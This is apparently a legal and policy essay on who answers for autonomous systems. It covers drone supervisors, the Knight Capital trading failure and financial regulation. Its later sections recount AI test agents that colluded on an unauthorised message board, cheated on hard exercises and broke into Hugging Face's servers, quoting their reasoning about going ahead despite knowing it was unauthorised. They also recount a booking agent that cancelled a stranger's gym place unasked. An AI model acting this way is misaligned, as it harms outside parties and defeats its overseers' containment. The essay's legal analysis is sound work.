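In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a separate set of rules that would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, compared with 55 under Part 107. According to the training firm Pilot Institute, responsibility would rest mainly with the operator, usually a company. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) describes an Operations Supervisor, whom the company would have to appoint to answer for overall safety, compliance and adequate staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the drones in the air. The Operations Supervisor would need suitable training or experience but no specific FAA certificate, according to Drone U's *New FAA Regulations*.

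These rules are not yet in force, and the final terms may differ from the proposal. The FAA sent its final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, and Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that its contents were not yet public. The FAA missed Congress's 7 December deadline, and the rule was still under review the next morning, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

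The proposed rules would still name a person. In crewed aviation, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. The FAA uses nearly the same words for the Operations Supervisor, but applies them to all of the company's drones. A pilot can control one aircraft, but a supervisor with hundreds of drones can control only the training, staffing, maintenance and conditions in which they fly. Like a security officer whose company lets an agent change firewall rules, the supervisor could fairly answer for those decisions but not for each turn a drone makes.

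The proposal would also shift some responsibility to people outside the company. Pilots normally have to watch for other aircraft and avoid them. According to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026), a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone, though not near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association objects that drones should be able to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. This seems reasonable, because a pilot may find it very hard to see a small drone, while the drone's operator can choose which sensors to install.

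Flight coordinators would have the same problem with attention as safety drivers, and it would grow with the number of drones. Suppose one coordinator watches 20 drones and each needs a decision about once every two hours. The coordinator would usually make about ten decisions an hour, but if a sudden storm reached all 20 drones at once and each decision took seven seconds, the last drone would wait more than two minutes. The company would have to let the software act first, and the coordinator might do little more than confirm its actions afterward.

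In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people feel about that kind of supervision. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose a response to each. An AI removed unsafe options, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one. People with one option made better decisions than the other groups, but felt less responsible when the drone crashed in the final round. People with two options did not make measurably better decisions than people with six. Participants could also reject every option, but did so less than 2 percent of the time, probably because refusing to act would not have saved the drone.

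The participants were not drone experts, no real drone was at risk, and feeling responsible is not the same as being legally liable. Still, the only restriction that made the drone safer also took away the human's choice. A company may have good safety reasons to adopt that restriction, but it could not then fairly blame a coordinator for choosing the only option on the screen.

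## Automated trading: limits set in advance and named managers

Trading software was sending orders too fast for people to approve long before there were fleets of drones, and regulators mostly don't require that approval. Trading firms must set limits in advance, have software check each order against them, and in many cases name the managers who are responsible for the whole arrangement. Just over a year after the American rule began to apply, a broker with poor limits lost $460 million in one morning.

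### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, an order router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would start on 1 August. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that nobody checked the work and that Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

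The eighth server still held a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The 2012 update also reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg began trading and did not stop when the orders were filled.

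The router made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw on a monitoring screen that a large position was building up, but the screen did not show the firm's limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then tried to fix the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had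 been working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

Approving each order would not have helped much, even if Knight could have hired enough people. The total was alarming, but the trades averaged about 100 shares, an ordinary size, so a reviewer looking at one of them would have had little reason to refuse it.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that the rule applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Some customers had been sending orders through a broker's connection without the broker checking the orders first.

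Under the rule, the broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself. Before an order goes out, software adds it to the existing total and blocks it if the new total would exceed a limit. If a fund has a limit of $10 million and $9.7 million in outstanding orders, the software would block another order for $500,000, even though there is nothing wrong with that order by itself. Because the broker sets the limit in advance, nobody has to decide how much the fund can afford each time it places an order.

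The software must also block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is outside set bounds or they seem to be duplicates. These checks catch orders that a trader might once have noticed, and they work at any speed. Other checks cover legal requirements, such as the rules on selling borrowed shares.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, or a customer in a hurry could loosen its own limits. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception, under which a broker may hand specific regulatory checks to a customer that is also a broker only if the customer is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for its own account.

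Finally, the broker must review at least once a year whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

The controls only have to be "reasonably designed", so a bad order is not automatically a violation, and a broker can be in violation before it sends one. The SEC found that Knight had been in violation since at least July 2011, more than a year before the router failed. An inspector who examined the router in the spring of 2012 could have found the missing controls and ordered Knight to add them. If the rule had held someone responsible only for each bad order, the inspector would have had no violation to act on.

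Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected that limit to the router. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second and $100 million in under a minute. Even a generous limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss if it had stopped the router automatically.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost, and other brokers probably learned more from the loss, which forced Knight to seek a $400 million rescue within days. Companies that run AI agents will not always get such a clear lesson, because an agent's mistakes may harm other people far more than they harm the company.

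### Tests, throttles and kill functions in Europe

Under the European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, a firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it. A person designated by senior management must authorise its launch and any substantial update. Before the launch, the firm must also set limits on what the algorithm can trade, in what amounts and on how many exchanges. Each year it must assess its trading systems and test whether they can handle twice their recent peak volume.

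Once the algorithm is running, software checks the price and size of each order, much as in America. The firm must also cap how many times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches the cap, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. This cap would probably have stopped Power Peg very quickly.

Firms must also have a kill function, which can immediately cancel all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange. Staff monitor trading in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of a problem. But at Knight's pace, someone who took one minute to decide whether to use the kill function would have let through about 90,000 more trades. It is therefore a poor substitute for automatic limits, though it is useful when something happens that the firm did not anticipate when it set the limits.

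Under these rules, people still decide on launches, updates and restarts, which are few enough to consider properly. They also decide on exceptions. If a firm wants to send an order its software has blocked, the risk department must check the order and a designated person must authorise it.

A mistake at Citigroup in London shows why it should be hard to override a limit. In May 2022 a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a $444 billion order. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. For the rest, a pop-up window listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the firm nearly £62 million in 2024. Unlike the automatic blocks, the warnings depended on the trader's attention, and they failed for much the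 same reason as coding agents' approval prompts.

### Who signs for the controls

Under the Market Access Rule, the named individual is the chief executive, who must certify each year that the firm's controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed the certification in March 2012, five months before the failure. Because of a drafting error he did not notice, he certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. He had also received a report containing certifications by eight senior employees, which had a similar error.

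A chief executive has time to read one document a year, so volume was not the problem here. All nine people believed Knight complied, but the reviews they relied on had never considered whether the router might malfunction. If the chief executive had read the certification more carefully, he would have corrected the wording, but the router would still have had no limits. The SEC's order was against the firm alone.

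Regulators also identify people below the named managers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register, under a rule listed in FINRA's *Market Access Rule*. In the European Union, a firm's report of each trade must identify the person or algorithm responsible for the decision. This resembles the signed header that the API Liability proposal would attach to every call, except that the firm can enter an algorithm's identifying code instead of a human's name. An investigator looking for a human then has to find out who authorised the algorithm, and that person is usually a better one to question.

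### Britain's Senior Managers regime

Britain has gone further in naming managers. After the 2008 financial crisis, senior bankers often avoided punishment because responsibility was spread across committees. The Senior Managers regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019, requires each senior manager to get regulators' approval. Each one also has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business that person answers for.

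If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager, but it must prove that the manager was responsible for the activity and did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began. Managers also have a personal duty to take reasonable steps to ensure their part of the business follows the rules, as Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* explains.

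Regulators have published few penalties against senior managers, and some had little to do with supervision. In 2018, for example, they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, earlier cases about launching and migrating IT systems are a partial guide to what regulators will expect with AI.

The closest of these cases is probably that of Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023 after finding that he had not done enough to make sure the company supplying the system was ready. He had to answer for relying on the supplier, not for each failed payment. A manager who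 launches an AI agent because its developer promises it is safe could be in a similar position.

The fine did little to compensate anyone. TSB itself paid regulators £48.65 million, about 600 times as much, and separately compensated its customers. Holding managers responsible may still change what they do before a launch, because a fine and a public finding can badly damage a career.

### What British regulators expect of AI agents

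The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which also enforces the Senior Managers regime, does not plan to write special rules for AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, British financial regulators think that existing rules, including that regime, already cover AI. Managers could still disagree about which of them is accountable. If a bank's agent gives bad mortgage advice, the head of mortgages might blame the technology, and the head of technology might blame the mortgage team's instructions.

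On 24 November 2026 the FCA published its expectations for AI agents. Albu reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they built the system or bought it. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in real time and under stress.

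The FCA had already commissioned a review of how AI would change retail finance. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) describes five roles for the human: using AI as a tool, working alongside it, taking its advice, approving actions it has prepared, or only observing while it acts within agreed limits. No firm that responded wanted to change the regime's model of accountability. But TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* notes that Mills was confident about the regime only in the first three roles. When people only approve or observe, the AI's work becomes less transparent. Mills told Health & Protection that the framework assumed "decisions made by people, approved by people".

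The FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand the AI systems they are accountable for, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). Some in the industry object that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand. The burden depends on what a manager has to understand. Nobody can fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer, and a rule requiring this would amount to a ban. But a manager can find out what an agent has permission to do, what would stop it, and who tested that. Knight's managers could have asked the same questions about the router without reading any code.

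The harder problem is that managers do not know how much of this is enough. Before there was any AI-specific guidance, Addleshaw Goddard found it hard to work out what "reasonable steps" meant for AI tools, because the existing guidance was generic and most enforcement cases predated the technology. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that they explained little about what the regulator expects. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reported his criticism before the November statement came out. The head of an algorithmic trading desk has a much clearer idea of what is enough, because detailed rules list the tests, limits and alerts the desk needs, but no comparable list exists for an agent that answers customers' emails.

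The regulators may soon find it easier to write such a rule. A bill described in Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) would take much of the detail of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime out of statute and leave it to the regulators.

### Convicting an officer who did not know

American food law can be much harsher on managers. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees and 12 warehouses. Federal inspectors found signs of rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. They wrote to Park, but when they returned to Baltimore in March 1972, some signs of rodents remained. Prosecutors charged Acme and Park with five counts of holding food where rodents could contaminate it. Acme pleaded guilty. Park said he had left sanitation to employees he trusted, and that a company lawyer had told him the manager in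 Baltimore was dealing with the problem. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each count.

The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Park* in 1975, by six votes to three. Lawyers call the rule it applied the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he knew of it. An officer can still defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. The dissenters objected that the judge had not told the jury it needed to find Park negligent.

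Some later penalties have been much heavier. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, a judge sentenced two executives of an Iowa egg company to three months in jail. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, although the government had not shown that the two men knew the eggs were contaminated.

This doctrine works well even for millions of actions, because prosecutors do not have to reconstruct who knew what about them. They can learn most of what they need from the company's organisation chart and the records of what its officers did about the problem. A British regulator has a harder job because it has to show what a reasonable manager would have done.

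But the doctrine could be very harsh if legislators extended it to AI agents. A manager who can shut down an agent can prevent everything it does, so a prosecutor could argue that no such manager is ever powerless. The manager could then be guilty of the agent's violation even after testing it carefully and setting sensible limits. Park's own case is less troubling because he had known for nearly two years that his company had trouble with rodents, and rodents are a common danger in food warehouses with well-known remedies.

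The doctrine also applies only to crimes that do not require a guilty mind, mostly under food, drug and environmental laws. A similar offence might make sense where an agent dispenses medicines, the precautions are well known and an officer has ignored warnings. It would be much harder to justify for harm that nobody had foreseen, and Matthias's objection to punishing people for what they could not control would apply fully.

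### Which of an agent's actions resemble orders

Orders are unusually easy to check because each has a price and a quantity, which a computer can compare with limits. Some of an AI agent's actions also come with useful numbers, but for others the available numbers have little to do with the possible harm.

| Agent's action | What a limit can check | What a limit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Amount, recipient, daily total, duplicates | Whether the company really owes the money |
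| Purchase | Price, quantity, seller | Whether it is the right thing to buy |
| Deletion | Number of files, location, existence of a backup | Whether anyone still needs the files |
| Email | Recipients, number of messages, attachments | Whether the text is false, confidential or makes a costly promise |
| Code change | Files affected, number of lines | What the code will do |

Payments are the closest match to trading orders. In separate guidance for consumers, the FCA describes several ways to authorise an agent, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). Preset limits work for a customer whose agent makes hundreds of small payments, as long as the limits cap the total as well as each payment.

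Purchases are a little harder to control with limits than trades are. The travel firm's agent bought 300 tickets for the wrong week, and a spending limit high enough to allow 300 tickets for the right week would have allowed those too. Limits on orders don't screen out bad investments either, but a trader who buys the wrong shares can usually sell them at a modest loss, while the travel firm's tickets were nonrefundable. The firm could set a much lower limit for nonrefundable purchases, or have the agent reserve seats that it can cancel within a day.

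Deleted files can be counted, but they have no market price. Ten thousand temporary files may be worthless, while a single file may be the only record of a customer's account. A limit on the number of files would stop an agent from wiping a whole disk but would not protect that one record. The company can avoid much of this problem by making deletion reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. Markets rely on reversal far less. After Knight's failure, exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks.

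The harm an email can do depends mostly on its words. A limit of 100 emails a day would keep an agent from flooding customers, but a single email can reveal a trade secret or promise a refund the company does not owe. Software can read each message and estimate whether it is dangerous, as it does for the actions of coding agents. Such software sometimes misses a bad message, whereas a working spending limit stops every payment above it.

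Knight's failure began with a code change, and limiting the size of the change would not have helped. Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, but that probably revealed little because the scheme that used it had not started. The SEC suggested other precautions for code changes, such as having a second person check the installation and retesting old code. Human review was therefore a sensible part of controlling code, even at a firm that traded thousands of times a second. It was feasible because Knight installed new code far less often than it traded. A company with hundreds of coding agents might have too many changes for people to check them all.

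Even in trading, limits do not catch everything. In the API Liability proposal's trading scenario, each order that comes close to manipulation could be within the limits on price and size, because the orders are suspicious as a pattern. Brokers therefore also have to look for signs of manipulation across many orders, and they can do some of that work only after the trades.

The Market Access Rule also has the advantage that orders have to reach an exchange through a broker, so the SEC can make brokers check them all. Most payments similarly go through a bank or card network, which could enforce a customer's limits even if the customer's agent ignored them. Albu reports that the FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. Emails and server commands, however, can take many routes. A company can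 try to force its agents to use one channel, but an agent that finds another also gets around the limits.

The rule requires direct control, so a broker generally cannot let customers run the checks on their own orders. This suggests that an operator should not let an agent change its own limits. If the booking agent can edit the file that contains its spending cap, the cap does not reliably limit what it spends.

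For payments and many purchases, a company could name one manager to answer for the limits, and a regulator could inspect those limits before anything went wrong. A manager responsible for emails or code would have to answer for less exact matters, such as how many bad messages the checking software misses and which changes a second person must read.

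## The Hugging Face intrusion: a hack that no human intended

Knight Capital's router followed its code, even though the staff had forgotten what was in it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet. Prosecutors would have had a fairly ordinary case against a human hacker who did the same, but American hacking law may not apply when no human intended the break-in.

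Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, and had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on very hard exercises searched other companies' systems for answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the models and datasets on its public site.

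An independent investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face's log held more than 17,000 events, and Fortune (2026) puts the number of actions at 17,600, most of which failed. That is about 25 actions for each attacking agent. One person spending 30 seconds on each action would need 147 hours to read them all, or nearly four weeks of full-time work. Hugging Face had AI agents read the log instead, which took hours.

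OpenAI could have noticed a problem without reading all 17,600 actions. The test was not meant to involve any outside company, so even one of these actions should have alarmed a careful reader. A random check of one action in a thousand would probably have included more than a dozen of them.

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and going online without permission. This was a warning sign, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and OpenAI resumed the tests. The company needed a rule about who must be told of such a finding and who can stop the tests, because adding reviewers would not have fixed this failure.

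Attaching a person's name to every call would not have helped much either. The agents used other people's credentials, so a record of whose key authorised each request could have led investigators to the wrong people. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the intrusion when it disclosed it on 16 July. It found out four days later, when OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents and told the company.

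### Why hacking law does not fit

Hamza Chaudhry, who leads work on AI and national security at Future of Life, told KQED that if a foreign state had done this on purpose, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". It would probably also be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking.

The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Its other main offences also require a particular state of mind, such as intent to defraud. By OpenAI's account, no employee intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents may have had something like an intention, but they are not legal persons, so nobody can prosecute them. Prosecutors therefore have no defendant who had the required intent.

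*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggests a way around this. One part of the CFAA covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to run a model that is very good at hacking, with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world.

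But recklessness in this provision applies only to the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional. The provision fits someone who deliberately breaks into a hospital's computers to look around and recklessly crashes them. Here, the intentional access is missing. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that starting the test amounted to intentionally accessing Hugging Face, which seems hard to argue when OpenAI had tried to keep the agents offline.

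Cohen and colleagues also cite the case of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although the program had needed no further direction from him. Morris had not meant to crash anyone's computer, and the court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he had. But he had written the program to enter computers he had no permission to use. They also cite a case in which a court let a claim go ahead against Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage. Porsche had presumably chosen to send that update. Neither case involved a program that entered a system its owner had tried to keep it out of.

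Older criminal law has a doctrine for people who act through someone or something that can't be guilty. If a man orders his dog to attack a neighbour, the law treats the attack as his. But the essay *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* explains that the doctrine applies only if the person intended the crime. It would cover someone who sent an agent to rob a bank, but not OpenAI, because no one there intended the hack.

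Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington and co-director of its Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. The lab quotes him as saying that a company would have to be "substantially certain the crime would occur" and go ahead anyway. He calls this recklessness, though it is closer to what criminal lawyers usually call knowledge. Recklessness ordinarily means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which would be easier to prove.

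President Trump had ordered the Attorney General in June 2026 to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI, including the use of agents to reach data unlawfully. The order may lead to more prosecutions of people who send agents to steal things, but it cannot remove the word "intentionally" from the hacking statute. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may have a similar gap, and asks whether it should be an offence to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real harm online.

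### What Hugging Face could still claim

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that laws written for human hackers could be hard to use in such cases because prosecutors must prove intent. He suggested state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices as alternatives, and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

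Under tort law, Hugging Face would most likely claim negligence. OpenAI could reply that nobody could have foreseen hundreds of agents organising themselves through a message board. But that would not matter if the type of harm was foreseeable, and a company that tests its software's hacking ability can foresee that the software might hack someone. The IMDA group's hypothetical assistant, which broke into a server while booking a class, is a harder case because nobody had given it a hacking task.

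The two companies would then dispute whether OpenAI took reasonable care. OpenAI could point to the isolation it had set up and the access it closed off in early July. Hugging Face could point to the reduced safeguards, the warning sign in late May and the decision to resume testing. Hugging Face might not have to reconstruct what each agent did. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A test meant to be isolated that ends up inside another company's servers may support a similar inference (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026)).

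Each new intrusion weakens the argument that nobody could have foreseen one. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and blamed a contractor's configuration mistake. The UK government's AI Security Institute began a set of tests on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts, though the attacks on outsiders failed (Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*). Calo thinks foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard" to prove from now on.

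Even if Hugging Face won, it might not recover much. It could seek the cost of the outside forensic specialists it hired, the machines it rebuilt and the credentials it replaced. However, American courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that costs someone money without injuring a person or damaging property. The CFAA does let victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion, but only if someone violated the statute. A violation requires intent, and no human intended this hack.

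Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. A plausible reason, suggested by a commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, is that technology companies are safer in the long run if they share information about security failures instead of suing over them. Not suing may be good for security, but it also means OpenAI might pay nothing under negligence law.

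The essay on whether OpenAI hacked Hugging Face compares the agent to a human employee. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, OpenAI would automatically have been liable, but when an agent does it, the victim must prove that OpenAI itself was careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom the essay mentions in connection with this comparison, has proposed strict liability for some frontier AI work, treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity like blasting with explosives. He would also allow punitive damages for some harms that could easily have been catastrophic. This would matter in cases like Hugging Face's, where the clean-up bill is a poor measure of how badly things could have gone. Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful.

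Regulators can enforce consumer-protection law even if the victim prefers not to sue. They have already brought cases against companies that allegedly misrepresented their safeguards before a breach. A case based on unfairness would be harder, since the Federal Trade Commission has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets, and OpenAI says that none of its own customers' data was affected. The commission would probably have to base its case on likely injury rather than actual injury.

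### A stranger removed from a gym waiting list

A much smaller incident in Australia raises the same problem for an ordinary user. A man named Andrew used OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, with Anthropic's Claude to book gym classes. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that, while testing what it could do, it had already cancelled the first person's place, which moved Andrew up to third. He told it to undo this, but it couldn't. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported the story on 10 August 2026, and The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* retells it with the agent's messages.

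Legal commentators disagreed about how hard the case is. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that this was an unknown area of liability in Australia. He said liability could fall on Andrew, on the designer of the agent software, on the developer of the model or even on the operator of the booking system. Jeannie Paterson, a law professor, thinks the law is clear: whoever deploys an agent can be responsible for foreseeable harm it causes, even if they didn't intend it, and the developer may be liable too (AInauten News' *AI agents aren't legally responsible for any harm that they cause* (2026) summarises her argument).

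Paterson's view follows ordinary negligence law, which avoids the problem of intent, but people can still dispute what Andrew should have foreseen. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had asked for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do. However, the ABC reported that the agent had cancelled the stranger's place before Andrew asked. A person who only wants a gym class would probably not expect that, at least the first time.

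It would be easier to hold a business liable. The law firm Mallesons advises that Australian organisations will often be liable for what their agents do, under consumer, contract and privacy law as well as negligence. Some of these rules apply only to conduct in trade or commerce, and Andrew was acting privately at home. The stranger lost a place in a queue, which is too little to sue over, and apparently nobody told them why.

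### What authorities had done by December 2026

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. By mid-August, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the intrusion. Axios took this as a sign of possible action under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime law. Such a request stops a company from deleting evidence that a later case would need, but it isn't an accusation against anyone.

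The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for negligent breaches as well as intentional ones, so it would not need to show that anyone intended to hack Hugging Face.

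It would still need to find a duty that OpenAI breached. The Act exempts some research and testing, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests. The model that drove most of the attack was for internal research only, which helps their argument. But it would be odd for a company to have fewer duties when it tests a model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards than when it sells a safer version to the public.

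The US Congress has begun to consider bills on who should be liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published on 2 December, still sees important gaps, especially for model developers.

### Judging the agent as if it were a person

The most direct way to supply the missing intent is to look for it in the agent. Under the criminal part of the no-fault proposal, a court would consider whether the agent had the state of mind that the crime requires. If it did, the company running the agent would be guilty, even if none of its employees had that state of mind. OpenAI would then be treated as if it had hacked Hugging Face itself.

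Some of the evidence for such a trial already exists, because the agents wrote down their reasoning. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", but that it still wanted the solution. If a human hacker had written this, a prosecutor could use it as evidence of intent. Another agent wrote that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. A different agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. It is unclear which of these two would count as having the guilty mind. A court might also have to decide whether 700 agents shared one intention or each had its own, and some jurors would refuse to believe that software can intend anything.

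Convicting companies on the evidence of their agents' written reasoning could also make that evidence disappear, because companies would have a reason to prefer agents that write less. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended that companies preserve this reasoning so that others can trace what the agents did.

The proposal's main attraction is that a company could not avoid liability by documenting its precautions. Ballard Spahr advises companies to record their risk assessments and who approved each decision to reduce safeguards, because such records can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. Keeping these records may encourage companies to take real care or only to produce paperwork. Negligence law can also discourage companies from looking for dangers, since a report that a model is risky becomes evidence against a company that deploys it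 anyway. If liability did not depend on what a company knew, the company could look for dangers without increasing its liability.

Strict civil liability has these advantages too, though, because they come from ignoring fault. A commenter on the post accepted that a dog's owner should pay for the stitches after a bite, but called it "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having intentionally bitten the victim. This seems right, because a court that convicts someone of intentional hacking tells the public that the person chose to hack, and here nobody did.

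The post's author replied that an AI has more in common with an employee than with a dog. An agent, unlike a tractor, might break into a neighbour's shed to steal seeds. But the comparison helps the proposal less than it seems to. Another commenter pointed out that American prosecutors rarely charge a company over one crime by a low-ranking employee, and that OpenAI would probably not have faced charges if a human employee had done the hacking. Prosecutors would charge the employee, who would also lose access to the company's computers. The author expected prosecutors to act if such crimes became a pattern, which is plausible, but then the proposal would do little about a first intrusion.

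One reader wanted to punish the model instead, by banning anyone from running it or closely related models until the developer had made it safer. The ban would at least stop the model that did the harm, and it could also apply to models that anyone can download. But thousands of businesses may rely on the same model. A shop that used it for customer service would have to shut that service down because agents in somebody else's test had misbehaved.

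The proposal would also apply to individuals who run a model themselves, and they could face prison where a company would face a fine. The obvious precaution would be to set up a limited company just to run the agent. If the agent then committed a crime, the defendant would be the company, which might own nothing. The author was willing to treat individuals more leniently, perhaps like employers. But then most defendants would face only fines, and the commenter who raised the objection wondered why civil liability would not work just as well.

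Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has made a similar proposal, which would let the state hold companies criminally responsible when AI systems under their practical control take part in crimes. Penalties would include fines, restitution and the suspension of business (Nair (2026), in *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes*). Much would depend on whether prosecutors had to prove that someone at the company knew.

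### Giving agents legal duties of their own

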